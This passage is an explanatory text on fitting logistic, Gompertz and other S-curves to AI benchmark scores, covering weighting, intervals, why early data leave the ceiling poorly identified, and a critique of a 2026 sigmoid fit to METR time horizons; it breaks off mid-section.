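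This method gives low scores too little weight because it treats a 2-point miss as equally bad at every score. On 500 tasks, the standard error is about 1 point for a score of 5% and 2.2 points for a score of 40%, so a 2-point miss is about two standard errors at 5% but less than one at 40%.

*Regression on logits* is the easiest method, since any spreadsheet can do it. The standard error of a logit is about 1/√(np(1 − p)), where n is the number of tasks and p is the score. With n = 500, it is 0.21 at a score of 5% and 0.09 at a score of 40%. An ordinary regression weights both points equally, which gives the noisier low score too much influence. A weighted regression corrects this by multiplying each squared residual by np(1 − p), which is 24 at 5% and 120 at 40%.

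The method fails for scores of 0% and 100%, whose logits are minus and plus infinity. A single model that solves nothing therefore makes the regression impossible, and dropping that model discards information about how low scores once were. The usual fix is to add half a task to both the solved and unsolved counts. On 500 tasks, this gives a score of zero a logit of −6.9. Adding a twentieth of a task instead would give −9.2. The data give no reason to prefer either amount, and the choice could easily change the slope.

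*Binomial likelihood.* The forecaster fits the curve to the counts of solved tasks, which are 25, 45, 75, 135 and 200 out of 500. If a model solves each task with probability p, the log-likelihood of x solved tasks out of n is x · ln(p) + (n − x) · ln(1 − p), plus a constant that does not depend on the curve. The forecaster takes p from the logistic curve, sums the log-likelihood over the five models, and finds the k and t0 that maximize the total. The result is again k = 1.29, t0 = 2.31 and a forecast of 71%.

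The likelihood weights each point according to its expected noise and also handles extreme scores. A model that solved nothing contributes 500 · ln(1 − p) to the log-likelihood, which is finite.

The three methods agree here because the five points lie close to a logistic curve. They differ when one score is off the curve. The next table shows each method's forecast for year 3 after a single score is lowered by 2 points.

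| Method | Original series | First score 3% instead of 5% | Last score 38% instead of 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares on raw scores | 71% | 72% | 68% |
| Regression on logits | 71% | 77% | 69% |
| Binomial likelihood | 71% | 74% | 69% |

The middle column is the most worrying. With the regression on logits, solving ten fewer tasks at year 0 raises the forecast for year 3 by 6 points, because a lower start makes the line steeper. Early scores on a hard benchmark are often the least reliable, because evaluators have had little practice running it.

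Binomial likelihood is usually the best of the three, but it assumes that scores scatter around the curve only because the number of tasks is limited. Models also differ from the trend because of their training, their scaffolds and their developers' priorities, and adding tasks does not reduce this scatter. MMLU has 15,908 questions by *EdgeBench*'s count, so the binomial standard error of a 50% score is 0.4 points, but successive models should not be expected to lie that close to any smooth curve. A more realistic statistical model adds a second source of error and estimates its size from the residuals. *Forecasting with growth curves* (1988) studied how the assumed errors affect logistic forecasts, and developed a logistic model whose error variance can depend on the level of the series.

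### Intervals around the forecast

A forecast of 71% needs a range. A confidence interval is a range for a fixed quantity, such as the height of the true curve at year 3. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, uses the term prediction interval only for a range that should contain a future observation, such as the record score. The prediction interval is wider because it also covers the scatter of scores around the curve.

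The quickest way to get an interval is from the curvature of the likelihood at its peak. If small changes in k and t0 make the data much less likely, the estimates are precise. For the invented series, the logit at year 3 is 0.89 with a standard error of 0.15, so the 95% interval (1.96 standard errors either way) is 0.59 to 1.19, which converts to scores of 64% to 77%. This is a confidence interval for the curve. The prediction interval for a new model's score on 500 tasks is wider, 63% to 78%, because the score has its own noise.

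Chatfield notes that an interval keeps its probability when the forecaster calculates it on a transformed scale and then transforms its limits back. However, if a forecast of the average is unbiased on a log or logit scale, transforming it back generally makes it biased.

To compute a **bootstrap interval**, the forecaster creates many artificial datasets from the real one, fits the curve to each, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the forecasts. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* uses 10,000 bootstrap samples to obtain a distribution of dates on which models will reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench. The middle of that distribution may differ from the forecast made from the real data.

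The simplest version of the bootstrap draws points at random from the original series, with replacement, until the new dataset is as large as the old one. This works badly with five points, because a sample contains 3.4 different points on average and there are only 126 possible samples, so 10,000 repetitions produce at most 126 different forecasts. Occasionally all five draws are the same point, which isn't enough to determine a line.

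The alternative is to keep the dates and add randomly chosen residuals to the fitted curve. Statisticians usually prefer this for time series because the observations are ordered and not independent. But it depends more heavily on the fitted curve, and the residuals are too small. A curve with two free parameters bends towards the five points it is fitted to, so its residuals are typically only 77% (√(3/5)) as large as the true errors, or about 63% with three parameters. Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam compared three ways of calculating intervals in *Prediction intervals for growth curve forecasts* (1995) and, as Chatfield reports, found the bootstrap intervals "far too narrow".

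**Profile-likelihood intervals.** These show how much the fit suffers when one parameter has the wrong value. *A practical guide for the generation of model-based virtual clinical trials* sets out the procedure:

1. Choose a range of values for one parameter, such as the steepness k.
2. Fix k at one of them.
3. Find the best values of all the other parameters, and record how good the fit is.
4. Repeat for the other values of k and plot the results.

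The 95% interval contains every value of k whose best log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the overall maximum. This threshold is half the value that a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom exceeds 5% of the time, as *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* explains. In the invented series, fixing k at 1.2 lowers the best log-likelihood by about 0.5, so 1.2 is in the interval, while fixing k at 1.1 lowers it by about 2.4, so 1.1 is outside. The interval is roughly 1.12 to 1.46.

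A profile takes more work than a standard error, but it does not assume a symmetric interval. It also shows when the data barely constrain a parameter, because the plot then stays flat over a wide range and may never drop by 1.92. *Parameter identifiability and model selection for sigmoid population growth models* uses profiles to check for this in data on coral reef regrowth, and notes that researchers often overlook whether the data can identify the parameters.

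**Bayesian intervals.** The forecaster first chooses a prior, a probability distribution that describes which parameter values are plausible before seeing the data. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling gives the posterior, which describes how plausible each combination of parameters is after seeing the data. The forecaster then draws many combinations from the posterior, calculates the score at year 3 for each, and takes the middle 95% of those scores. Adding random noise to each score before taking the middle 95% gives a prediction interval.

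With few points, the prior can matter as much as the scores. Sandberg and colleagues estimated a logistic curve's ceiling in this way from five noisy points on its lower half. The true ceiling was 1, and their prior gave equal probability to every ceiling from 0 to 2. Over 500 repetitions, the average estimate was 0.88, or 1.04 when they supplied the true steepness. They present this as evidence that knowledge of the underlying process helps. The evidence is weaker than it looks because the prior's average was already 1. Supplying the steepness also raised the standard deviation of the estimates from 0.14 to 0.19, so a typical single estimate was about as far from the true ceiling as before.

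### Doubt about the curve itself

All of these intervals measure the forecast's uncertainty on the assumption that the true curve belongs to the chosen family. If a second forecaster uses the same five scores and the same binomial likelihood but fits a Gompertz curve with a ceiling of 100%, her forecast for year 3 is 59%, with a 95% confidence interval of 54% to 64%. The logistic interval is 64% to 77%, and the two do not overlap before rounding.

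The Gompertz curve is not obviously wrong either. If it were the true curve, chance would produce misses as large as hers about 30% of the time with 500 tasks. The logistic curve makes the data about five times as likely, which is some evidence for it but not decisive. If the forecasters began with equal confidence in the two curves and considered no others, they should now give the logistic curve a probability of about 84%. Weighting the two forecasts by their probabilities gives an interval of roughly 56% to 76%, which is more than 50% wider than the logistic interval. Including other curve families or other ceilings would usually widen it further.

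Chatfield cites an example from the statistician David Draper, who took ten economic models that forecasters had proposed for predicting the oil price from data up to 1980 and compared their forecasts for 1990. The forecasts were often far apart, and none of the ten prediction intervals contained the actual price. Most published intervals include only the uncertainty about the future given the selected model, which Draper estimated was only about 20% of the overall uncertainty in this case.

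An analyst tries several curves, picks the one that fits best, and then calculates the interval as if that curve had been the only candidate. This neglects the uncertainty about which curve is right. The fit also looks better than it is, because the analyst used the same data to choose the curve and estimate its parameters. Chatfield mentions neural networks fitted to airline data whose one-step forecast errors were about twice as large as their errors on the data used for fitting. The ratio was higher for the more complicated networks, which had fitted better. Sandberg and colleagues argue that if early data contain little information about an S-curve's ceiling, choosing a family in which the ceiling can be calculated from those data yields only "spurious certainty".

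### Goodness of fit as a guide

The fit does not reveal which family of curve is right. In the invented series, the exponential and the Gompertz curve both fit the five scores with an RMSE of 1.4 points, but the exponential forecasts 122% for year 3 and the Gompertz forecasts 59%.

Meade and Islam (1998), in *Technological Forecasting*, collected 29 curves that earlier work had recommended for forecasting the spread of new technologies, and sorted them into three classes by when growth is fastest. They then simulated datasets from known curves to test whether the usual measures of fit could identify the right one. The measures could often identify a class of possible curves, but finding the best curve was much harder. In a passage that Sandberg and colleagues quote, Meade and Islam concluded that "measures of fit alone give inadequate guidance for model identification".

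Later comparisons agree. *EdgeBench* fitted four S-curves to agents' average scores against time since the start of the run, rather than against release date, for runs of up to 72 hours. On a scale of 0 to 100, the RMSE was 0.390 for a logistic curve in log time, 0.398 for a curve based on the normal distribution, 0.402 for a Gompertz curve in log time and 0.404 for a Weibull curve. A straight line in log time did clearly worse at 0.717, though it had one parameter fewer. The data favour an S-shape, but the four S-curves fit too similarly to show which one is best.

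*EdgeBench* prefers the logistic curve because of a proposed mechanism in which solved parts of a task help the agent solve the remaining parts, so progress is fastest when there are many of both. This mechanism is a better reason for choosing the curve than a difference of 0.008 in RMSE. But it concerns one agent learning during one run, and gives no reason to expect a logistic curve across successive model releases.

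R² is even less useful for choosing between S-curves. Almost any rising curve gets a high R² on cumulative data, as it does on a record series. Molina-Cuevas fitted several curves to cumulative Covid-19 cases up to 28 April 2020. For the United Kingdom, the Richards curve had an adjusted R² of 0.9999 and levelled off at about 228,000 cases, while a four-parameter logistic had an adjusted R² of 0.9990 and levelled off at about 174,000.

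Molina-Cuevas used the AIC instead, which is −2 times the log-likelihood plus 2 for each parameter. A difference of Δ between two curves' AIC values corresponds to an evidence ratio of exp(Δ/2). On the daily Covid-19 data, the AIC ruled out the logistic curve by an enormous margin. The margin is probably exaggerated, because the method treats each day's cumulative total as an independent measurement, but the ranking is credible.

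Benchmarks offer far less data. Converted in the same way, Krakauer's AIC values for MMLU give the logistic curve a weight of 40%, the Gompertz curve 36% and the straight line 23%. On GPQA Diamond, the line gets about 0.1%, and the other two split the rest almost equally. Even these weights may overstate the support for the S-curves. For small samples, statisticians add 2p(p + 1)/(n − p − 1) to the AIC, where p is now the number of parameters and n the number of points. With seven points, this adds 20 for a four-parameter curve and only 3 for a line, which would put the line far ahead on MMLU. But the line must eventually pass 100%, which the scoring rule doesn't allow, and no statistic calculated from those seven points takes that limit into account.

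Meade and Islam recommend combining forecasts from several curves. In their simulations, the combinations tended to beat the individual forecasts. For the invented series, a plain average of the logistic and Gompertz forecasts is 65%. This average excludes the exponential's 122% because combining is useful only for curves that are possible.

*Forecasting the Diffusion of Innovations* (Meade and Islam, 2001), a literature review, adds that simpler curves tend to forecast better than complex ones, and that short-term forecasts are good indicators of whether a curve is appropriate. An easy test is therefore to hide the latest score and try to predict it. In the invented series, the actual score for year 2 was 40%. Fitted only to the first four scores, the straight line predicts 32% for that year, the Gompertz curve 35%, the logistic curve 40% and the exponential 47%.

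This test distinguishes the exponential curve from the Gompertz curve, which the RMSE could not do. The exponential's prediction is 7 points too high, and the Gompertz's is 5 points too low. The logistic curve does well because the invented scores lie close to a logistic curve. With a real benchmark, a single hidden score could favour the wrong curve by luck, and it tests a forecast only six months ahead. Hiding the last two or three scores in turn gives a fairer comparison, but in a series of five it leaves as few as two points to fit.

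## Why early scores do not reveal the ceiling or the midpoint

The logistic forecasts for the invented benchmark used a ceiling of 100%. If the forecaster also allows lower ceilings, logistic curves that fit the same five scores well give forecasts for year 5 ranging from 50% to 97%.

### How little the ceiling affects a low score

Write A for L · exp(−k · t0). The formula for the logistic curve can then be rearranged as

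y = A · exp(kt) · (1 − y/L)

The first part, A · exp(kt), is the exponential that the curve resembles at low scores. The ceiling L appears separately only in the bracket, which keeps the curve below the exponential by y²/(L − y). At a score of 5%, this gap is 0.26 points if the ceiling is 100% and 0.45 points if it is 60%. To tell the two ceilings apart at that score, a forecaster must detect a difference of 0.19 points, but the standard error on 500 tasks is about 1 point. The benchmark would need about 13,000 tasks to reduce the standard error to 0.19 points.

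Even that assumes the forecaster knows A and k. In practice both are estimated from the same scores, and their fitted values can offset most of the ceiling's effect. In the worked example, lowering the ceiling from 100% to 60% reduces the bracket at year 2 from 0.60 to 0.36, but raising k from 1.28 to 1.54 makes exp(kt) 69% larger at that date, which cancels the reduction almost exactly.

Early scores do not reveal the midpoint either. Rearranging the definition of A gives t0 = ln(L/A)/k, so even scores that determine A and k fairly well do not determine t0 if L is unknown. Doubling L delays the midpoint by ln(2)/k years, or about half a year when k is 1.28. Statisticians call parameters like L and t0 weakly identified, which means that very different values fit the data almost equally well.

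### The same five scores with other ceilings

To fit a curve with a ceiling of 60%, the forecaster divides each score by 60% before taking the logit and draws a least-squares line as before. The scores were 5%, 9%, 15%, 27% and 40%, so the logits are −2.40, −1.73, −1.10, −0.20 and 0.69. The line has a slope of 1.54 a year and crosses zero at year 1.6. The table compares this fit with three others.

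| Ceiling | Steepness k | Midpoint | RMSE in points | Forecast for year 3 | Forecast for year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.77 | Year 1.3 | 1.6 | 47% | 50% |
| 60% | 1.54 | Year 1.6 | 1.0 | 54% | 60% |
| 80% | 1.36 | Year 2.0 | 0.6 | 63% | 79% |
| 100% | 1.28 | Year 2.3 | 0.5 | 71% | 97% |

The typical residual is about 1 point with a ceiling of 60% and half a point with a ceiling of 100%. The standard error of a score on 500 tasks is 2.0 points at year 1.5 and 2.2 points at year 2, so both curves fit the scores to within sampling error. Yet a forecaster who used the 60% ceiling would report that the benchmark passed its midpoint months ago and has 20 points left to gain, while one who used the 100% ceiling would report that the midpoint is still to come and that 60 points remain.

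The binomial likelihood also leaves the ceiling uncertain. The five scores are less than twice as likely under a ceiling of 100% as under a ceiling of 60%. The 95% profile-likelihood interval for the ceiling runs from about 50% to 100%, and it stops at 100% only because scores cannot go higher. Without that limit, the interval would have no upper end, because even a pure exponential fits the five scores almost as well as the curve with a ceiling of 60%.

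### Three scores without noise

In principle, three scores are enough to determine a logistic curve, as Sandberg and colleagues point out, provided that they contain no noise. For three evenly spaced scores, let z1, z2 and z3 be their reciprocals (1 divided by the score). The ceiling is then given by

1/L = (z1 · z3 − z2²) / (z1 + z3 − 2 · z2)

The next table applies this formula to scores of 5% at year 0 and 40% at year 2, with different scores at year 1.

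| Score at year 1 | Ceiling | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | None | None |
| 15% | 165% | Year 3.0 |
| 16% | 91% | Year 2.2 |
| 17% | 70% | Year 1.8 |
| 18% | 60% | Year 1.5 |

The standard error of a 15% score on 500 tasks is 1.6 points, so luck alone could easily produce any of these results. With 14% in the middle, the score grows by a factor of 2.80 in the first year and 2.86 in the second. Growth has not slowed, so no logistic curve passes through the three points.

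The errors are also lopsided. Raising the middle score from 15% to 16% lowers the ceiling by 74 points, while lowering it to 14% removes the ceiling. Most forecasters would reject an infinite ceiling or one of 165%, but a ceiling of 70% looks plausible. If they discard or cap only the impossible results, their remaining errors will mostly be underestimates.

### Curves that early data cannot tell apart

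So far the only obstacle has been noise, which more tasks and more models would reduce. Sandberg and colleagues argue that there is a deeper one. They replace the logistic growth equation with the more general

growth rate = k · H(y) · y

where H is a damping function that starts at 1 when y is zero and falls to 0 at the ceiling. The logistic curve is the special case in which H falls in a straight line, H = 1 − y/L. This is what lets the early part of a logistic curve carry information about its end: a slight slowdown at the beginning determines how the rest of the slowdown must go. With other damping functions, that link can break.

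In the paper's clearest example, H stays at exactly 1 until y reaches half the ceiling, then falls in a straight line to 0. Every such curve is a pure exponential up to half its ceiling. The paper plots four, with ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5, and they coincide until each reaches half its own ceiling. Even infinitely many perfect measurements below that level would not reveal which curve is right. If benchmark scores followed this pattern, curves with ceilings of 60% and 100% would be identical up to a score of 30%.

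Waiting for the midpoint does not always help. In another of their examples, the curves coincide up to a midpoint at a value of 0.5. H then falls at a different rate for each curve, so the ceilings are 1, 0.83, 0.75 and 0.67.

These damping functions have artificial kinks, but a mixed population can have much the same effect. In one simulation, 10% of people belonged to one group and 90% to another, with different levels of immunity and different incubation periods. Two quite different settings of these values gave the same case numbers for 18 days, and then the curves diverged strongly. The blog post *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* states more generally that early data contain no information about the turning point or the maximum if different factors cause the early and the late damping.

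Suppose 60% of a benchmark's tasks require short repairs, and 40% require a skill that no current model has, such as keeping track of a very large program. Early scores depend only on the short repairs, so they would look the same whether models were one year or ten years from acquiring the missing skill. A forecaster might notice this division by reading the tasks, but could not infer it from the scores alone.

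### When the scores begin to show the ceiling

In the logistic formula, the ceiling has little effect on early scores. If A and k stay fixed and the ceiling rises by 1 point, the score rises by approximately (y/L)² points. This is 0.01 points when the score is at a tenth of its ceiling, 0.25 points at the midpoint and 0.81 points at nine tenths. By contrast, the effect of a small change in the steepness k at a given date is proportional to y · (1 − y/L), which is greatest at the midpoint and shrinks towards zero near the ceiling.

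Sandberg and colleagues report the same shift from a sensitivity analysis of a growth model. Early data are informative about the steepness but reveal little about the ceiling, and after the midpoint this reverses. They also show this by mapping the mean squared error for different combinations of the ceiling L and the midpoint t0. With only the earliest points, a vast range of combinations fits equally well. As more points are added, the range narrows to a long curved band in which a higher ceiling goes with a later midpoint. The band shrinks to a single minimum only when the data cover enough of the curve.

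In *A brief exploration of S-curves*, an Oxford thesis on energy technologies, Wagenvoort (2026) found a similar flat ridge five years before the midpoint of a simulated curve and a much sharper minimum five years after it. Fitting software will still return one point on the ridge, to several decimal places, and the forecaster has to check the neighbouring points to see that they fit almost as well.

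The trade-off between ceiling and steepness in a fit can be mistaken for a real relationship between them. Debecker and Modis, in *Poorly known aspects of flattening the curve of COVID-19*, fitted logistic curves to the epidemics of 25 countries and found that higher ceilings went with lower steepness. They see this as support for an earlier simulation study that found the same correlation. But all 25 curves were more than 95% complete, so their ceilings were well determined, and the correlation probably reflects differences between the epidemics. In an early fit to one benchmark, the estimates would show the same correlation even if the true curve never changed.

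### Why fits flatten too early

Early data leave the ceiling uncertain, and they also tend to bias forecasts in one direction, because fits tend to put the midpoint near the present. A logistic curve's midpoint is at half its ceiling, so these fits also put the ceiling near twice the current score. On the invented benchmark, where the latest score is 40%, the fitted ceiling would be about 80%.

Sandberg and colleagues fitted a new logistic curve to a simulated epidemic at each successive date. Until the true midpoint arrived, the estimated midpoint kept moving later with each fit. A forecaster who refitted the curve every month before then would have predicted each time that growth was about to slow.

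They concede that twice the current level is a reasonable guess for someone who knows nothing about the ceiling, because on one standard way of expressing such ignorance, the ceiling is equally likely to be above or below that value. But an S-curve is usually near zero or near its ceiling, so it is unlikely to be at the halfway point, where that guess puts it. They therefore suggest treating a ceiling estimated before the midpoint as a lower bound, or as an upper bound if there is reason to think that damping sets in strongly at low values.

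Their historical examples support the same conclusion. Since the geologist M. King Hubbert's forecasts of 1956, others have repeatedly predicted that world oil production would soon peak, but it has continued to rise. A paper from July 2020 predicted that Covid-19 would infect 14.12 million people in total, but the count was at least ten times higher by September 2021. These cases are only illustrations, because Sandberg and colleagues chose forecasts that had failed, not all of the oil forecasts used S-curves, and almost any curve fitted to the first wave of infection would have missed the later ones.

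Simulations are better evidence because the true ceiling is known. Wagenvoort generated 10,000 series of 50 yearly points from a logistic curve, with moderate noise on the logit scale, and fitted curves to them. The table gives the ceilings estimated when the series had reached 5% of the true ceiling, as multiples of that ceiling.

| Fitting method | Median estimate | Middle half of estimates |
|---|---|---|
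| Regression on logits | 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.55 |
| Least squares on raw scores | 0.7 | 0.2 to 20 |

Both median estimates were too low, even though the fitted curve belonged to the correct family. The regression on logits also placed the midpoint about three years too early. Least squares on raw scores had the better median but was less trustworthy, because a quarter of its estimates were more than 20 times too high, which made its average forecast far too high. The same downward bias appeared with a Gompertz curve and with other kinds of noise. It disappeared once scores reached between 10% and 40% of the ceiling, depending on the setting.

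These results also show that the fitted ceiling is not always about twice the current level. At 5% of the true ceiling, the median estimate of 0.4 was eight times the current level, and the median midpoint was about seven years in the future instead of the correct ten. The fits still put the ceiling too low and the midpoint too early, but by less than the rule implies. Benchmark forecasters usually have much worse data than fifty points with little noise, and with five points the bias should be stronger.

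*Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* (Van den Bulte and Lilien, 1997) found the same bias in the Bass model, an S-curve used in marketing to model the spread of new products. The estimated ceiling was often close to the last observed number of buyers. Across twelve innovations, each 10% rise in the observed number raised the estimated ceiling by about 5%. Simulated data that followed the Bass model exactly gave effects of about the same size, so the bias can arise even when the model is right. Under realistic conditions, the estimated ceiling could be 20% too low. The bias depended on the noise, the number of data points and how far the data were from the ceiling.

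A more flexible curve does not solve the problem. When Van den Bulte and Lilien added free parameters to the model, the estimates drifted more as data came in. In *Long-term forecasts of the COVID-19 epidemic*, Richards curves closely matched the case counts of two Brazilian states up to mid-2020. For São Paulo state, the curve gave a final total of 2,276,152 cases, which the paper describes as highly unrealistic.

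When the fitted curve has the wrong shape, early estimates of the ceiling can be too high as well as too low. *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates* found that the estimated ceiling falls as data accumulate if the true curve has a longer late tail than the Bass model allows, and rises if it has a longer early tail. A benchmark with a group of very hard tasks has a long late tail, so an early fit might well overestimate its ceiling.

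### Modis's remedy and his error tables

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis has, by his own count, fitted 15,000 to 20,000 logistic curves over 22 years. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007), he warns that the fitted curve flattens "as early and as low" as the fitting procedure allows, whatever program is used. Noise makes this worse because it widens the range of curves that fit acceptably.

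His remedy is to fit the curve several times with different weights on the points and keep the fit with the highest ceiling. That fit usually gives the most weight to recent points, which contain the most information about the slowdown. The method relies heavily on the forecaster's judgement, as he admits, and it gives the most influence to the points whose errors can distort the fit most. *Asymptotic estimates of SARS-CoV-2 infection counts and their sensitivity to stochastic perturbation* fitted logistic curves to French case counts from March 2020. Dropping the most recent days changed the fit much more than dropping the earliest ones, although R² was above 0.99 every time. On a benchmark, one lucky recent record could therefore raise the estimated ceiling a great deal.

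The remedy also failed when Modis himself used it to forecast the number of American Nobel laureates. Ten years later, his forecast was 18% too low. He replies that this was within the expected error and that he had been unlucky. That is a reasonable defense, but the error was in the same direction as the bias he had tried to remove.

The expected error comes from a simulation study that he carried out with Alain Debecker. They fitted about 35,000 logistic curves to artificial data and drew up tables of the uncertainty in L, k and t0. A forecaster looks up the error of each data point, the portion of the S-curve that the data cover and the desired level of confidence. The summary in Modis (1994), *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, gives a rule of thumb: if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the ceiling will be accurate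 to within 20% with 90% confidence. (His 2007 article gives almost the same rule with 95% confidence.)

A benchmark can meet the accuracy condition fairly easily. On 500 tasks, the standard error is below 10% of the score once the score is above about 17%, though differences between models add scatter. It is harder to tell whether the data cover half of the curve, because that depends on the ceiling, which the fit is meant to estimate. The five invented scores cover 40% of the curve if the ceiling is 100%, but two thirds of it if the ceiling is 60%. A fit that wrongly flattens early will therefore seem to satisfy the rule, and the tables will make it look more reliable than it is.

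Some forecasters reject all such early estimates. In his section of a large review, *Forecasting* (Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues, 2020), Modis cites Marinakis and Walsh for the view that no ceiling determined before the midpoint is trustworthy. He points to the tables as a way to quantify the uncertainty instead. The simulations suggest that the midpoint is not a sharp boundary. With 50 points and little noise, Wagenvoort's estimates lost their bias before the midpoint, but five scores on 500 tasks that reach 40% are consistent with any ceiling from 50% to 100%. A typical benchmark has seven to ten records at most, so it is safer to distrust any ceiling estimated before the midpoint.

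Wagenvoort also tried to remove the bias. His method uses the estimated steepness and noise, which are nearly unbiased, to simulate many series with a known ceiling. If the fits to those series recover only 40% of that ceiling on average, the method divides the original estimate by 0.4. This worked well on simulated data. When the data reached only 5% of the ceiling, the median corrected estimate was roughly right, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.6 to 1.25 times the true ceiling. But the forecaster must know what kind of noise the data have, and the correction gets worse when noisy data are also sparse. It is poorly suited to a record series, because such a series is short and its errors depend on each other.

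### When early estimation works

The most useful information a forecaster can get from outside the scores is the ceiling. Knowing it can greatly improve the forecast, because only k and t0 remain to be estimated. Sandberg and colleagues discuss a rule of thumb from the Covid-19 literature that predictions become reliable once the data pass a third of the ceiling. They point out that the paper that proposed the rule greatly underestimated the ceilings, so the rule could be trusted only when the ceiling comes from independent evidence. If its ceiling is 100%, the invented benchmark has already passed a third of it. The forecaster still needs to know the shape of the curve, because a Gompertz curve with the same ceiling gives 59% for year 3, not 71%.

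Knowing the steepness k also helps in theory. Dividing the logistic formula by exp(kt) gives y · exp(−kt) = A · (1 − y/L). A forecaster who knows k can plot the left side against the score y, and the points should form a straight line that reaches zero at the ceiling L. With k = 1.28, the line through the five invented scores reaches zero at about 100%. Using a value of k 10% higher moves that point to 73%, and using one 10% lower moves it to nearly 200%. On a real benchmark, the steepness depends on both the spread of task difficulty and the pace of AI progress, and few forecasters know either to within 10%.

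In one simulation by Sandberg and colleagues, supplying the steepness improved the average estimate of the ceiling. The data were very poor, which helps explain why the prior had so much influence. The true values of the five points were 0.007, 0.018, 0.047, 0.119 and 0.269, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, so the first three points were mostly noise.

The third aid is symmetry. If the second half of the curve mirrors the first, a forecaster who has seen the first half can rotate it 180 degrees around the midpoint to get the rest, and the ceiling is twice the score at the midpoint. Assuming symmetry requires evidence about the tasks and models, such as evidence that there are about as many very hard tasks as very easy ones and that models are improving steadily. The method also works only after the midpoint, and the midpoint is hard to recognise at the time. On the invented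 benchmark with a ceiling of 100%, the midpoint is at year 2.3. The fitted curve gains 15.8 points in the half-year after year 2, 14.7 in the next and 11.4 in the one after that. Each measured gain is the difference between two noisy scores and has a standard error of about 3 points, so the slowdown would not stand out until more than a year after the midpoint, when scores were already above 80%.

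## A disputed sigmoid fit to METR's time horizons

In February 2026, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons and found that the curve's midpoint had already passed. The fit can now be checked against models released since then.

### The 50% time horizon

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on software tasks and has models attempt the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure with 170 tasks, which take people anywhere from a second to 30 hours. For each model they fitted

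p = σ(β · (ln h − ln t))

where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes people, β is the steepness and h is the horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%. With a horizon of 2 hours and a β of 0.86, a model has an 80% chance on a 24-minute task and a 20% chance on a 10-hour task. This logistic curve describes one model across tasks of different lengths. Dates come in only afterwards, when METR plots each model's h against its release date.

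The time horizon h is a length of time, and the formula sets no upper limit on it. Kwa and colleagues note that a future general AI could technically have an infinite horizon. Exponential growth can therefore continue, whereas the 100% maximum would soon stop it in a percentage score. The lack of a limit also makes a logistic fit harder, because the ceiling has to be estimated from the data alone. On SWE-bench Verified, a forecaster can at least rule out ceilings above 100%.

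Task length is also an uneven scale of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A bend in the plotted horizons could therefore come from the tasks' uneven difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially.

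### METR's reasons for not fitting a sigmoid

Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon against release date, which gave a doubling time of 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240). In an appendix on alternative curves, they report that linear and hyperbolic curves fitted badly. They write that the early part of a logistic curve looks very similar to an exponential, and that without signs of levelling off it is "essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau". They had only 11 frontier models, and thought extra parameters were more likely to cause overfitting than to improve the forecast.

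METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that small differences in the data could produce very different ceilings. It also calls the logistic curve a poor fit, which isn't quite right, because a logistic curve with a distant enough ceiling fits an exponential series as well as an exponential does. The problem is the ceiling, which the data only weakly constrain.

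Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) write in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR estimated a sigmoid in the same appendix, found an inflection point far in the future, and ruled out an early plateau on that basis. The appendix gives no such estimate, because METR had declined to estimate a midpoint.

### Fifteen models and a midpoint in June 2025

Ge and colleagues fitted the three-parameter logistic curve by least squares to the raw horizons of the 15 models that METR labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The fitted midpoint was 6 June 2025. With horizons measured in minutes, the mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, which corresponds to typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes.

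These numbers also limit the curve's ceiling, which is twice its value at the midpoint. On the midpoint date, 6 June 2025, OpenAI's o3 held the record with a horizon of about 110 minutes. If the curve was near that value, its ceiling was about 3.7 hours. The 15 squared errors sum to about 411, so no single error exceeds about 20 minutes. GPT-5, released two months later, had a horizon of 137 minutes, so the curve had reached at most about 157 minutes by then. It was lower at the midpoint, so the ceiling must be below 5.3 hours.

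Their other model multiplies two technologies:

h = γ1 · base · (1 + γ2 · reasoning)

Both "base" and "reasoning" are sigmoid functions of a model's release date, and the reasoning term applies only to models trained to reason at length. Ge and colleagues propose that base models improved exponentially and then slowed, while reasoning kept overall growth going. The fitted midpoints are 21 November 2024 for base capabilities and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. They prove that a product of evenly spaced sigmoids climbs steeply and then levels off after the last midpoint. Any product of these bounded curves must level off, so the proof is not evidence that AI progress will. As they acknowledge, the model assumes that progress stops without another breakthrough, and whether to expect one is a question for people who know the field.

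They write that their goal is "not to establish a rigorous forecast of our own" but to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, and they call continued exponential growth plausible. Their abstract makes the stronger claim that the data do not support exponential growth, even over shorter periods. They repeat both statements in the version for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, under a blunter title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. A plateauing curve that fits about as well as the exponential is enough to show that the forecasts are fragile, but the claim in the abstract requires evidence that the exponential fits worse. Their evidence for that is the errors of 27 and 340.

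### What the squared errors compare

Both errors are in-sample, and the sigmoid has three parameters to the exponential's two.

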